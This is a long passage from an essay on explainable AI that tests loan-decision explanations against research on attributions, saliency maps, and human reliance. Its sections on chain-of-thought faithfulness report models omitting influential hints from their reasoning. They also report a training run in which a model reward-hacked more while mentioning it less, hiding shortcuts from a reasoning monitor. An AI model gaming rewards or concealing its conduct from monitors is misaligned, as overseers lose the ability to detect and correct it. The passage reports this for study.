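Zerilli and colleagues still support a right to an explanation of automated decisions, but they object to explanations that describe a system's internal workings. When people justify a decision, they usually name the one or two considerations that settled it, in a few sentences. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls explaining behaviour in terms of beliefs and desires the *intentional stance*, and Zerilli and colleagues want explanations of algorithms to work at the same level. The bank would tell the applicant that it considered the debts too large for the income, without describing the thousand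 trees.

Günther and Kasirzadeh (2022) argue that we should sometimes hold algorithms to a higher standard than people. If a machine malfunctions because of a technical detail, an explanation in terms of beliefs and desires won't reveal the fault. Suppose the bank's software misplaces a decimal point and records debts of £2,000 as £20,000. "The system believed that the debts were too high" is a fair description and may be enough for the applicant to spot the error, but the engineer who has to repair the software needs to know how it read the number. Günther and Kasirzadeh also mention, without developing the point, that people, unlike machines, have a right to privacy that protects them from intrusive scrutiny.

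Scale is another reason to hold a model to a higher standard than a person. A prejudiced loan officer affects only the applicants they see, and an applicant can ask for a colleague's opinion. A model used throughout the bank repeats the same mistake for everyone it affects. But a model is also much easier to test. The bank can submit the same application a thousand times, changing one detail each time. A loan officer given the same test might get tired, remember the previous version or try to look impartial.

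The comparison with people shows that we shouldn't require a model to explain itself perfectly before anyone may use it. But it doesn't justify accepting false reasons from a model, since an applicant who follows false advice is harmed whether a person or a model gave it. A bank could also measure how much human and machine reasons differ in reliability. It could give loan officers and the model the same old applications, record the reasons for each decision, and then change the facts that those reasons mention. If an officer or the model gives debt as the reason for a refusal but still refuses an otherwise identical application with much lower debts, the stated reason was probably incomplete or false.

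## Do explanations reflect what the model did?

Explanations of a model's decisions can be false, just as people often give false reasons for their own decisions. An explanation is *faithful* if it correctly reflects what the model did, a property NIST calls explanation accuracy. A legal duty to give reasons does not protect people if a bank can satisfy it with false ones. An organisation deciding whether explanations are worthwhile will overestimate their benefits if it wrongly assumes they are true. Rudin argues for readable models, and Ghassemi and colleagues argue for testing instead of explanations, partly because they consider explanations of black boxes unreliable. Both arguments would be weaker if such explanations were reliable.

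### One refusal, two main reasons

The earlier Shapley calculation compared the applicant with someone who had a higher income and low debt, and it gave 30 points to income and 10 to debt. Suppose the bank instead compares the applicant with someone who also has a low income, but has low debt and scores 50. The applicant's score of 70 is 20 points higher, and the two people differ only in debt, so debt receives all 20 points and income receives none.

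The model and the decision are the same, but the main reason has changed from income to debt. The table compares these two references with the earlier high-debt one and with an average.

| Reference | Reference score | Points for income | Points for debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher income, low debt | 30 | 30 | 10 |
| Higher income, high debt | 30 | 40 | 0 |
| Low income, low debt | 50 | 0 | 20 |
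| Average over all four combinations of income and debt | 45 | 17.5 | 7.5 |

Every row is correct, because each compares the applicant with a different reference. The first row explains why this applicant scored higher than someone with a better income and smaller debts, and the third explains why they scored higher than someone else on a low income. The mathematics determines how to divide the points once someone has chosen a reference, but not which reference to choose. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) notes that SHAP typically uses the training data as its reference, while another method, Integrated Gradients, typically uses a single example, such as an all-black image.

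An income of £45,000 would have lowered the score from 70 to 30, but an applicant could easily read "Income: 0 points" in the third row as meaning that income made no difference. A bank that reports attributions should therefore say whom it compared the applicant with, and choose the reference by the same rule in every case. More generally, *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) cites research showing that the party giving an explanation can manipulate it.

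### Explanations that ignore the model

Researchers often explain an image classifier with a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that supposedly mattered most. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether these maps depend on the model at all. A map that shows what a network has learned should change when random values replace the network's learned weights.

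"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" used two tests. The first replaced the network's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the new maps with the original. The second shuffled the labels on the training images and trained a new network on them. This network could only memorise its training images, so it got more than 95% of them right but did no better than guessing on new ones.

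Two methods, GradCAM and the plain gradient, passed because their maps changed substantially. The plain gradient measures how much a tiny change in each pixel would alter the output. Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed. Their maps barely changed in the first test, even when every weight was random.

After the researchers randomised several blocks of layers, the Integrated Gradients map still showed the outline of a bird. But the signs, which indicate whether a pixel counted for or against the answer, no longer matched those in the original map. Someone who judged the map by eye could have thought it still explained the network.

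Adebayo and colleagues compared saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without using the model or its training data. Some of the maps looked strikingly similar to the edge detector's output. A map can therefore look convincing just because it follows the outline of the object in the image.

The bank could run a similar check on its refusal letters by replacing the thousand trees with random ones and generating the letters again. If the new letters still listed income and debt as reasons in the same proportions, the letters would not be describing the model.

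However, the results of these tests depend partly on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the first test with images of two objects, such as a digit and a shape, only one of which determined the correct label. Guided Backpropagation passed this version, with maps that highlighted the relevant object and differed visibly from those of a random network. The original test can fail a method that works, because when an image contains a single bird, a good map of a trained network and a meaningless map of a random one may both highlight the bird.

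Passing the test is also limited evidence that a map is correct, because a map can change with the model and still highlight the wrong pixels, and researchers usually have no correct map to compare it with. A more recent paper, *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), applied the test to HiT, an image classifier designed to show people how much each patch of the picture counts. HiT's maps changed greatly when the researchers randomised its weights. This shows that the maps depend on what HiT learned, which is a minimum requirement for an explanation.

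### When methods disagree

If two explanation methods describe a bank's decision differently, the bank has to decide which to rely on. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used methods such as LIME and SHAP at work. Twenty-two said they almost always used several methods on the same output, and 21 said they had often seen the methods disagree. One interviewee described a refused loan where one method showed a bankruptcy contributing to the refusal and another showed it favouring approval.

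The data scientists cared whether the methods agreed on the most important inputs, their order, and whether each input raised or lowered the score. They didn't expect the numbers to match, because different methods use different scales. Krishna and colleagues turned the data scientists' concerns into measurements. Suppose one method ranks the top three inputs as income, debt and time in job, and another ranks them as debt, missed payments and income. Both lists include income and debt, so their *feature agreement* is 2/3. But no input has the same position in both lists, so their *rank agreement* is 0.

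They then compared six methods on four datasets:

- **Defendants.** For a neural network trained on COMPAS data with seven inputs, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the inputs in roughly opposite orders.
- **Loan applicants.** Disagreement was generally stronger on a German dataset of 1,000 applicants. This dataset has 20 inputs, so there are more ways to disagree.
- **News articles.** When each word was an input, rank agreement on the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs.
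- **Photographs.** LIME and a version of SHAP agreed closely about which regions of a picture mattered, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Two gradient-based methods that scored individual pixels had a correlation of only 0.001.

Disagreement also tended to be at least as strong for neural networks as for logistic regression. This is a problem because people most need post-hoc explanations for models that are too complex to read.

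In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed people pairs of explanations for the same output and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favourite method, or didn't know how to decide.

Explanations can disagree and still be correct. The Shapley and LIME figures for the refused loan were both correct, and they differed because the two methods measure different things. But the bank can't give a bankruptcy as a reason for refusing a loan if the bankruptcy helped the applicant. When methods disagree about whether a factor helped or hurt, the bank has to check its effect in the model itself.

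*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree about them more often. Developers could then decide how much disagreement to accept. The bank would face fewer difficult choices, but two methods can agree on a misleading explanation. Comparing methods is useful mainly for finding disagreements, which the validator can then investigate.

### What an attribution cannot reveal

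Bilodeau and colleagues proved that some widely used attributions can't reliably answer the questions people ask of them. Their theorem covers every method with two properties, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients:

- *Completeness* (much the same as Lundberg and Lee's local accuracy): the attributions add up to the difference between the output and the average reference output.
- *Linearity*: if a model just adds up a separate function of each input, each input's attribution depends only on its own function.

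Suppose someone wants to know whether the applicant's risk score rises or falls as debt increases from about £20,000. They see only the attribution and have to answer "rising" or "falling". In statistics, *specificity* is here the probability of answering "rising" when the score does rise, and *sensitivity* is the probability of answering "falling" when it falls. Both are worst-case figures, taken over all the models that the attribution might be describing. The theorem states that for any rule the person might use,

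$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

The two probabilities therefore can't add up to more than 100%. Tossing a coin (50% for each) and always answering "rising" (100% and 0%) both reach that total, so the attribution isn't guaranteed to do better than guessing. The same holds for any other pair of behaviours, such as responding to an input and ignoring it.

The theorem holds under two assumptions. First, the input can vary continuously around the applicant's value, and the reference includes values outside the range the question is about. Second, the family of models is flexible enough to include ones that behave in the specified way near the applicant and follow simple bent lines elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size satisfy the second assumption, but models that are just weighted sums don't, and attributions usually describe them correctly.

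An invented example shows why the proof works. Take the reference applicant with a low income and a score of 50, and suppose that person owes £10,000. Here are two models that treat debt differently:

| Debt of an applicant with a low income | Score from model A | Score from model B |
|---|---|---|
| £10,000 (the reference) | 50 | 50 |
| £15,000 | 50 | 80 |
| £20,000 (the applicant) | 70 | 70 |

Both models give debt an attribution of 20 points, because each scores the reference at 50 and the applicant at 70. Yet paying off £5,000 gets the applicant the loan under model A and raises the risk score to 80 under model B. The attribution depends on how the model treats the reference, so it may be a poor guide to what happens close to the applicant. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that a flexible family of models contains one for every combination of attribution and behaviour near the applicant.

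An attribution of zero can mislead in the same way. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain entry criteria had no effect on the measured survival benefit. The theorem shows that this doesn't follow. Such conclusions might be no more reliable than guesses, which would matter if hospitals used them to decide who could join a trial.

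This result concerns the worst case, and attributions might be more reliable on the models that developers train in practice. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets and computed attributions for 20 examples per network. They used the attributions to predict whether increasing an input would raise the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that input. They then checked the predictions by changing the inputs and running the networks again.

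SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing on both questions. On simple tabular data, plain gradients and LIME could do better because they use only the model's behavior near the example. On images, every method did about as well as guessing.

The theorem doesn't strictly cover the bank's thousand trees, because their scores change in steps rather than along lines. But the example above uses only three points, and a set of trees could easily produce model B. An attribution is still a correct answer to the question it was designed for, which is how to share out the difference from a reference, but it is a mistake to treat it as advice about what to change.

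### Language models' written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This *chain of thought* may leave out something that influenced the model, although it looks like an ideal explanation because the model produces it on the way to the answer.

Suppose a bank asks a language model to assess a loan application, and the file contains a note from a branch manager who wants to refuse it. The model recommends refusal and cites only income and debt in its explanation. If the model recommends approval when the bank removes the note, then the note changed the decision and the explanation left that out.

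Researchers measure faithfulness in much the same way. They ask a question, ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer, and select the cases in which the model switches to that answer. The faithfulness rate is the share of these cases in which the chain of thought acknowledges the hint. In 2025, Anthropic researchers did this with six kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that they found rates of 25% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1.

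Young extended the test to 12 models whose weights are public. The models answered 498 multiple-choice questions with and without hints that pointed to wrong answers. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models were not consistently more faithful.

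The kind of hint also made a large difference:

| What the hint told the model | Share of cases in which the model acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata lists this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grading system expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% |

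The models most often acknowledged hints that involved breaking rules and least often acknowledged social pressure. The branch manager's note resembles the professor's opinion, so it may be the kind of influence a model often leaves out of its explanation. But these figures come from exam questions with planted hints, so they may not apply to loans.

The results also depend heavily on how acknowledgments are counted. Young mainly used another language model to judge whether the reasoning relied on the hint to reach the answer. A second procedure first searched for telltale phrases and counted any match as an acknowledgment. On the same cases, the second procedure gave an overall acknowledgment rate of 82.6%, compared with 69.7% for the main method. For the professor's opinion, the rates were 97.3% and 53.9%, perhaps because the reasoning can mention the professor without indicating that the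 opinion changed the answer.

Young measured faithfulness of 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, nearly twice Anthropic's figure for the same model. But Young's hints were more explicit, the grading was more lenient, and the model may have been updated between the two studies. It is therefore unclear whether newer models are more faithful. A regulator that required "80% faithfulness" would also have to specify the hints and the grader.

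The answer a user reads can be much less faithful than the model's reasoning. Using a rough keyword search, Young found that about 87.5% of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, but only about 28.6% of the final answers did. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of its chains of thought and none of its answers. If a bank sent only the model's answer, applicants could miss an influence that was clear in the reasoning.

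Written reasoning may also come to cover less of what a model does. According to a TechCrunch report reposted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026), OpenAI's Astra model uses a technique called recurrent depth, which lets it operate outside the sequential reasoning typical of such models. If a model works out more without writing it down, readers can learn less from the text, even if every sentence in it is true.

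### A training run that taught a model to hide shortcuts

Training can make written reasoning less faithful. Developers often reward a model for results, and the model may learn to get the reward through a shortcut, such as passing a test without solving the problem. This is called *reward hacking*. If developers penalise the model when it writes about taking a shortcut, it can avoid the penalty by taking the shortcut without writing about it.

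Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), contains evidence that training can make a model's reasoning a less reliable record of what it did. Google analysed a small training run that put pressure on the model's reasoning as well as its results. Over the run, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent, but features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

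Someone monitoring only the reasoning would have concluded that the problem was shrinking when it was getting worse. If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26%, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled (1.26 × 36.4 / 11.2 ≈ 4.1).

Google also looked at a comparable run in which the training process no longer had access to the reasoning. In that run, the model mentioned hacks at a roughly constant rate, which suggests that the pressure on the reasoning caused the drop. The run was small and wasn't part of any model Google released, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other models. Even at the end of the run, the model mentioned nearly two thirds of its hacks.

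Penalties on the reasoning aren't the only possible cause. Young reports that in Anthropic's study, when training for results led models to exploit hints more often, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

### Which errors matter for which use

A chain of thought, like a short refusal letter, can leave things out and still be useful. Young cites researchers who argue that written reasoning can help people monitor a model even if it doesn't fully match the model's internal process. To catch misconduct, a monitor needs the reasoning to reveal the misconduct, but not every other influence on the answer.

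Faithfulness can also be measured once someone has said what the explanation is for. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task first and then running the model many times. The bank can already check a counterfactual this way. To find out whether the model uses an applicant's postcode, it can change the postcode on thousands of applications and count how many scores change. This takes more computation when several inputs matter in combination, but the bank doesn't have to trust an attribution.

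Each test measures only one quality. *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE* (Dehghani, 2025), a master's thesis, adapts the approach behind LIME to language models. The method estimates each word's influence by changing words in a prompt and measuring how much the output shifts. The thesis scores the results separately for several qualities, including stability (whether slightly different prompts get similar explanations), fidelity (how closely the simple model imitates the real one) and faithfulness. Separate scores matter because a stable explanation can be worthless. The Guided Backpropagation maps were so stable that they barely changed when the network became random.

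The table suggests which errors the different users of an explanation could accept.

| Purpose | Acceptable errors | Unacceptable errors | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell applicants what to change | Leaving out other changes that would also work | Suggesting a change that doesn't lead to approval | Run the altered application |
| Tell applicants the main reasons | Slightly wrong sizes | Naming a factor that played no part, or getting its direction wrong | Change each named factor and see how the score moves |
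| Help validators find faults | Some false leads, since validators investigate each one | Giving the same explanation whatever the model has learned | Randomise the model and compare |
| Show that a model ignores an input, such as ethnicity | Almost none | Reporting zero for an input that affects the score | Vary the input across many applications |
| Monitor a language model for misconduct | Leaving out harmless influences | Leaving out the misconduct | Plant known temptations, and check actions as well as reasoning |

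Validators can tolerate the most errors, because they lose only time when an explanation misleads them. LIME explanations showed that a newsgroup classifier relied on message headers, which was useful even if the individual weights were imprecise, since the researchers could confirm the problem in the data. But an applicant who is misled may spend a year paying off a debt that didn't affect the decision.

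The hardest thing to show with an attribution is that a model ignores an input. The refused applicant's income received 0 points under one choice of reference, although changing it could move the score by 40. If a bank offered a similar zero as proof that its model ignores ethnicity, a supervisor should ask how the score changes when the bank changes that input. To catch indirect discrimination, the supervisor would also need each group's error and approval rates.

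## Do explanations help people make better decisions?

An explanation can be true and still not help the person who reads it. Suppose the bank shows its loan officers each applicant's risk score with an accurate list of the factors that raised it. The officers might catch more of the model's mistakes, or they might find the list convincing and stop looking for them.

Explanations can serve four different aims, and an explanation that achieves one may fail at another.

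| Aim | In the loan case | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the model | The officer can guess what score another applicant would get | Compare people's guesses with the model's outputs |
| Catch its errors | The officer notices that a score is wrong | Show people wrong outputs and count how many they correct |
| Decide better with its help | The officer and the model together misjudge fewer applicants | Compare them with the officer alone, the model alone, and the officer using the model without explanations |
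| Contest or change an outcome | The applicant spots a false record, or pays off the right debt | Find out what applicants understand, what they do and whether it works |

### A readable model of apartment prices

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people who understand a model notice when it goes wrong. In four experiments, 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices using a model that added up either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight. Some participants saw how much weight the model gave each feature, while others saw only its predictions. The predictions were the same for everyone.

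People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at guessing what it would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who used an eight-feature black box, even though the model was more accurate than they were on typical apartments.

The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so its price was much too high. People who could see the weights corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. A second experiment, with prices typical of the whole United States, gave the same result. By analogy, a loan officer who knows the points table by heart may still miss that it doesn't suit an unusual applicant.

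### Deciding together

Many early studies reported that explanations made people's decisions more accurate. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI in these studies was usually much better at the task than the people. Anything that made people agree with it more would therefore have raised their accuracy. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with AI help, while the AI alone was right 87.0% of the time.

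Bansal and colleagues chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. One group saw the AI's answer and its confidence level. Other groups also saw an explanation, such as the review with its most influential words highlighted.

On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw an explanation reached 88%. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the three tasks, even when a person wrote them. They tended to raise accuracy when the AI was right and lower it when the AI was wrong. Book reviews were an exception, perhaps because most people could easily see the AI's mistakes.

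*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. People with AI help did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (0.5 is a medium effect). But they did worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 standard deviations (0.2 is a small effect). Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference.

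Whether the person or the AI was better at the task did matter. When people were better, the combination usually beat both. In one study, people classified bird photographs correctly 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. When the AI was better, adding a person usually made the results worse than the AI's own. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI. If so, a bank can't assume that an explanation will help someone who is poor at judging loans decide when to overrule the model.

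### Clinicians with a biased model

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations protect professionals from a faulty model, as regulatory guidance had suggested they might. In the study, 457 hospital clinicians diagnosed patients who had acute respiratory failure, using written descriptions, test results and chest X-rays. Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%.

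| Help from the AI | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 |
| Standard model with explanations | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 |

The explanations recovered about 2 of the 11 points lost to the biased model, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so we can't conclude that the explanations were useless. But even a gain of 7.2 points would not make up the full loss.

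The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a similar result with a sound model. Thirty-five neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy without AI and 87.7% with an AI prediction. Their accuracy was 88.5% when they also saw a map of the areas that influenced the prediction, which was not a significant further gain.

### Language models that explain their answers

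Language models usually give reasons for their answers without being asked, but these reasons may not describe how the model reached the answer. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult factual questions along with a language model's answers, half of which were wrong. Adding an explanation raised the share of people who answered correctly from 67.2% to 78.2% when the model was right, but lowered it from 21.8% to 17.2% when the model was wrong.

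People could not tell good explanations from bad ones. On a scale of 1 to 7, they rated the justification at 5.52 on average for right answers and 5.51 for wrong ones. Explanations also made people less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. For correct answers, the share who wanted to ask one fell from 71% without an explanation to 28% with one.

In this experiment, explanations raised people's accuracy by 11.0 points when the model was right and lowered it by 4.6 points when it was wrong. If people reacted the same way to a model with a different error rate, explanations would raise their average accuracy whenever the model was right more than about 30% of the time (11.0 × 0.3 ≈ 4.6 × 0.7). An explanation can therefore improve decisions on average and still make people worse at catching errors. This matters to an applicant whom the model wrongly refuses, because they depend on the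 loan officer to notice the mistake.

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) used a task close to our running example. The 306 participants each judged ten loan applicants, first alone and then with advice from a model that was right 70% of the time. One group saw only the advice. Another had a dashboard with SHAP attributions, counterfactuals and other explanations. The remaining groups got the same kinds of explanation by chatting with either a program that followed fixed rules or a language model.

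The table includes one of the two rule-based chat groups. The middle column shows how often people who were right at first stuck to their answer when the model's advice was wrong. The last column shows how often people who were wrong at first switched when the advice was right.

| Explanations | Kept a right answer | Gave up a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | 35% |
| Dashboard | 29% | 50% |
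| Rule-based chat | 23% | 60% |
| Chat with a language model | 11% | 48% |

Each group had only about 60 people, who received wrong advice on about three applicants each, so the exact percentages are uncertain. But every kind of explanation made people significantly more likely to abandon a right answer. Overall accuracy was between 62% and 67% in every group, with no significant differences, and people would have been more accurate if they had always followed the model. The language model group took the longest, averaging 62 minutes compared with 34 for the dashboard group, and ended up with a worse understanding of which features mattered.

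The best evidence that explanations help comes from a study of specialists. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 radiologists diagnosed 20 difficult cases, some with help from GPT-4, an older language model. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation. A list of five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification, did not significantly improve accuracy. When GPT-4's first suggestion was wrong, radiologists who saw these lists followed it in 63% to 80% of cases, compared with about 30% for those who saw step-by-step reasoning.

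GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it gave only a diagnosis, so part of the benefit may have come from better answers. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where GPT-4 was either right in every format or wrong in every format, the reasoning had no significant effect. But this comparison left out many of the cases in which AI help mattered most, so the reasoning itself may still have helped. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that language models' suggestions helped less experienced doctors but not specialists. Biased suggestions greatly reduced the benefit, and adding the model's reasoning didn't restore it.

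In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone followed their 2024 meta-analysis with one on generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, they used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers. People with AI help again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone, by 0.35. This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. The researchers call this result exploratory. They tested many factors without correcting for the number of tests, and experiments with explanations may have differed from the others in other ways.

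Judging by the newer experiments, explanations from language models may help people more than the explanations in earlier studies did, especially when the model is usually right. There is still little evidence that they help people notice when the model is wrong.

### Why explanations make people agree

*Overreliance* means accepting an AI's output when it is wrong. One likely cause is that people take the presence of an explanation as a sign that the AI is competent. A participant in the study by Kim and colleagues said that answers without explanations were "too hard to trust." In another paper, He and colleagues suggest that exploring explanations makes people think they understand the system better than they do.

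Checking an explanation also takes effort. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer was easier than doing the task alone. The officer can easily check "Debts of £20,000 raised the score" if the applicant's bank statement is on the same screen, but accepting the score is much easier than checking it if the statement has to be requested from another department.

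Too much detail can distract people from what matters. In the apartment experiments, people who saw all eight weights were the worst at guessing what the model would predict, and their own price estimates were the least accurate. In the fourth experiment, some participants saw a note pointing out that an apartment was unusual. With this note, people who saw the weights corrected the model about as well as everyone else, which suggests the numbers had distracted them from the extra bathrooms.

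People also judge reasoning by its conclusion. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that people's trust in a model's chain of thought depended mostly on whether they agreed with the answer, even when the reasoning contained errors. An officer who already doubts an applicant may therefore accept a poor argument for refusing them.

### Designs that reduced overreliance

Kim and colleagues found that links to sources made people less likely to accept a model's wrong answers. When a wrong answer came without an explanation, 78.2% of people accepted it if it had no links and 68.2% if it did. Adding an explanation to the links cancelled most of this benefit, raising acceptance to 76.9%. The links were real and mostly relevant, but 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one.

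Visible contradictions also made people more careful. People accepted 83.3% of wrong answers with consistent explanations, but 69.7% of those with self-contradictory ones. Developers who edit out every inconsistency without correcting the answer could therefore remove a useful warning.

Another approach is to make people think before they see the AI's output. In the third apartment experiment, participants estimated every price themselves before they saw the model. Those who then saw its weights corrected its mistakes better than people had in the first two experiments. Researchers call designs that interrupt automatic agreement *cognitive forcing*. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), such designs have reduced overreliance, but people tend to find the most effective ones frustrating. *AI Watchdog* reports that three cognitive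 forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations when 373 people assessed psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

Developers can also train a model to write explanations that lead people to the right decision. In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (Shu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), volunteers judged whether a person or an AI had written a short text. Leading language models, which are good at this task themselves, gave them hints about what to look for. The volunteers were right only 51.3% of the time, hardly better than guessing. The hints tended to list signs of a human author even when an AI had written the text.

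Shu and colleagues used 21,263 of these decisions to train a program that predicts how people will respond to a given explanation. They then trained a language model to write explanations that the program predicted would lead to correct decisions. In a new randomised experiment, people who read these explanations decided correctly 63.8% of the time, at least 8 percentage points more than any comparison group. One comparison group read explanations from a model trained to match people's preferences, so the explanations people like are not necessarily the ones that help them decide correctly.

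A bank would find this method hard to use because it requires knowing the right decision for each training example, and the bank has no repayment records for people it refused. If the bank used its own past decisions instead, it would train the model to steer loan officers toward repeating those decisions.

### People affected by decisions

A loan applicant can check some facts, such as the size of their own debts, much more easily than the loan officer can, and doesn't need to judge the model's overall accuracy. If explanations help most when checking is easy, they should help applicants find false records.

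Helping applicants change the outcome is harder. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (2024) examined models trained on three credit datasets and calculated which refused applicants could get approval by changing one feature. With every model, some applicants needed to change two or more features at once, and others had no way to get approval. In one case, those with no way to get approval made up 22.2% of the people refused. A letter that gives them the true main reasons for the refusal could still mislead them if they assume that working on those things will help.

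People can also misread a correct counterfactual. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) gives the example of a 32-year-old who earns $50,000 and has $4,000 in the bank. The bank refuses a loan and says the balance is too low. The applicant may assume that any larger balance would be enough, or that the same advice applies to people in similar circumstances, but with a complex model either assumption may be wrong. The paper proposes a card that tells people which conclusions they can safely draw. In our example, the letter might say that the bank would approve the loan with debts of £15,000 *or less*, if the bank has checked that this is true.

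The advice must also be realistic. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) asked 41 people which changes to their income, credit score and other features they would accept. Their answers depended on both the size of the change and what they thought they could achieve. One participant ruled out any pay rise above 20% because it would mean changing jobs. A bank could ask applicants about their limits before suggesting changes.

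None of these three studies followed refused borrowers to find out whether the advice got them a loan. A lender could check this in its own records by comparing the approval rates of people who reapplied after receiving different letters.

### Developers and auditors

Developers and auditors are more likely to benefit from explanations than a loan officer with a few minutes per case. They can use an explanation as a starting point, then change the inputs and check whether the model responds as expected. Ribeiro and colleagues used this approach to find that the newsgroup classifier relied on message headers. Caruana and colleagues found that having asthma lowered the risk their pneumonia model predicted for a patient.

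These examples show that explanations can reveal serious faults, but not how often they do. The researchers were demonstrating their own methods and had no comparison group looking for the same faults without those methods. Explanations can also lead technical experts to trust models too much, as they did with data scientists in research cited by Bansal and colleagues. A bank could measure the benefit by planting known faults in test models and giving explanation tools to only some of its validators.

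### How far the experiments apply

Most participants in the apartment and review experiments were online workers doing short tasks for a few dollars. The first three apartment experiments paid a flat fee, so participants had little financial reason to check the model carefully. Bansal and colleagues paid a bonus for every correct decision, and explanations still didn't significantly improve decisions. *AutoAnalysis* found that online workers tended to benefit less from AI than other participants did. Loan officers know more about lending than these workers and have more at stake, but they also see hundreds of similar cases and may stop expecting mistakes if the model is rarely wrong.

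Expertise reduces overreliance but doesn't eliminate it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, the accuracy of the least experienced radiologists fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and that of the most experienced from 82.3% to 45.5%. The researchers had first built up trust with ten correct suggestions in a row. They didn't test explanations.

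Some studies can't detect overreliance. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reported a benefit from explanations but tested only cases in which the advice was correct, so more agreement with it would always look like an improvement. The review of medical imaging research rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias.

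### What each audience needs

These results support different requirements for different readers. A supervisor shouldn't accept that human review works just because loan officers see explanations on a screen. The bank could mix applications whose scores are known to be wrong into the officers' normal work, and count how many they catch with and without explanations. It could also ask officers for their own judgment before showing the score, put the applicant's documents next to the reasons, and flag unusual applications. If the explanations don't help officers catch more errors, the bank needs another safeguard.

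An explanation helps applicants if they can use it to find a false record and choose a change that would alter the decision. NIST's principle that explanations should be meaningful supports this standard. Asking people whether a letter is clear isn't enough, since participants in the study by Kim and colleagues gave almost identical ratings to explanations of right and wrong answers. The bank could give sample letters to people with no financial training, ask what they would do next, and then run the changed applications through the model.

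Validators need access to the model as well as to explanations of it, because they have to test any fault an explanation seems to reveal.

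## What can be asked of language models and agents?

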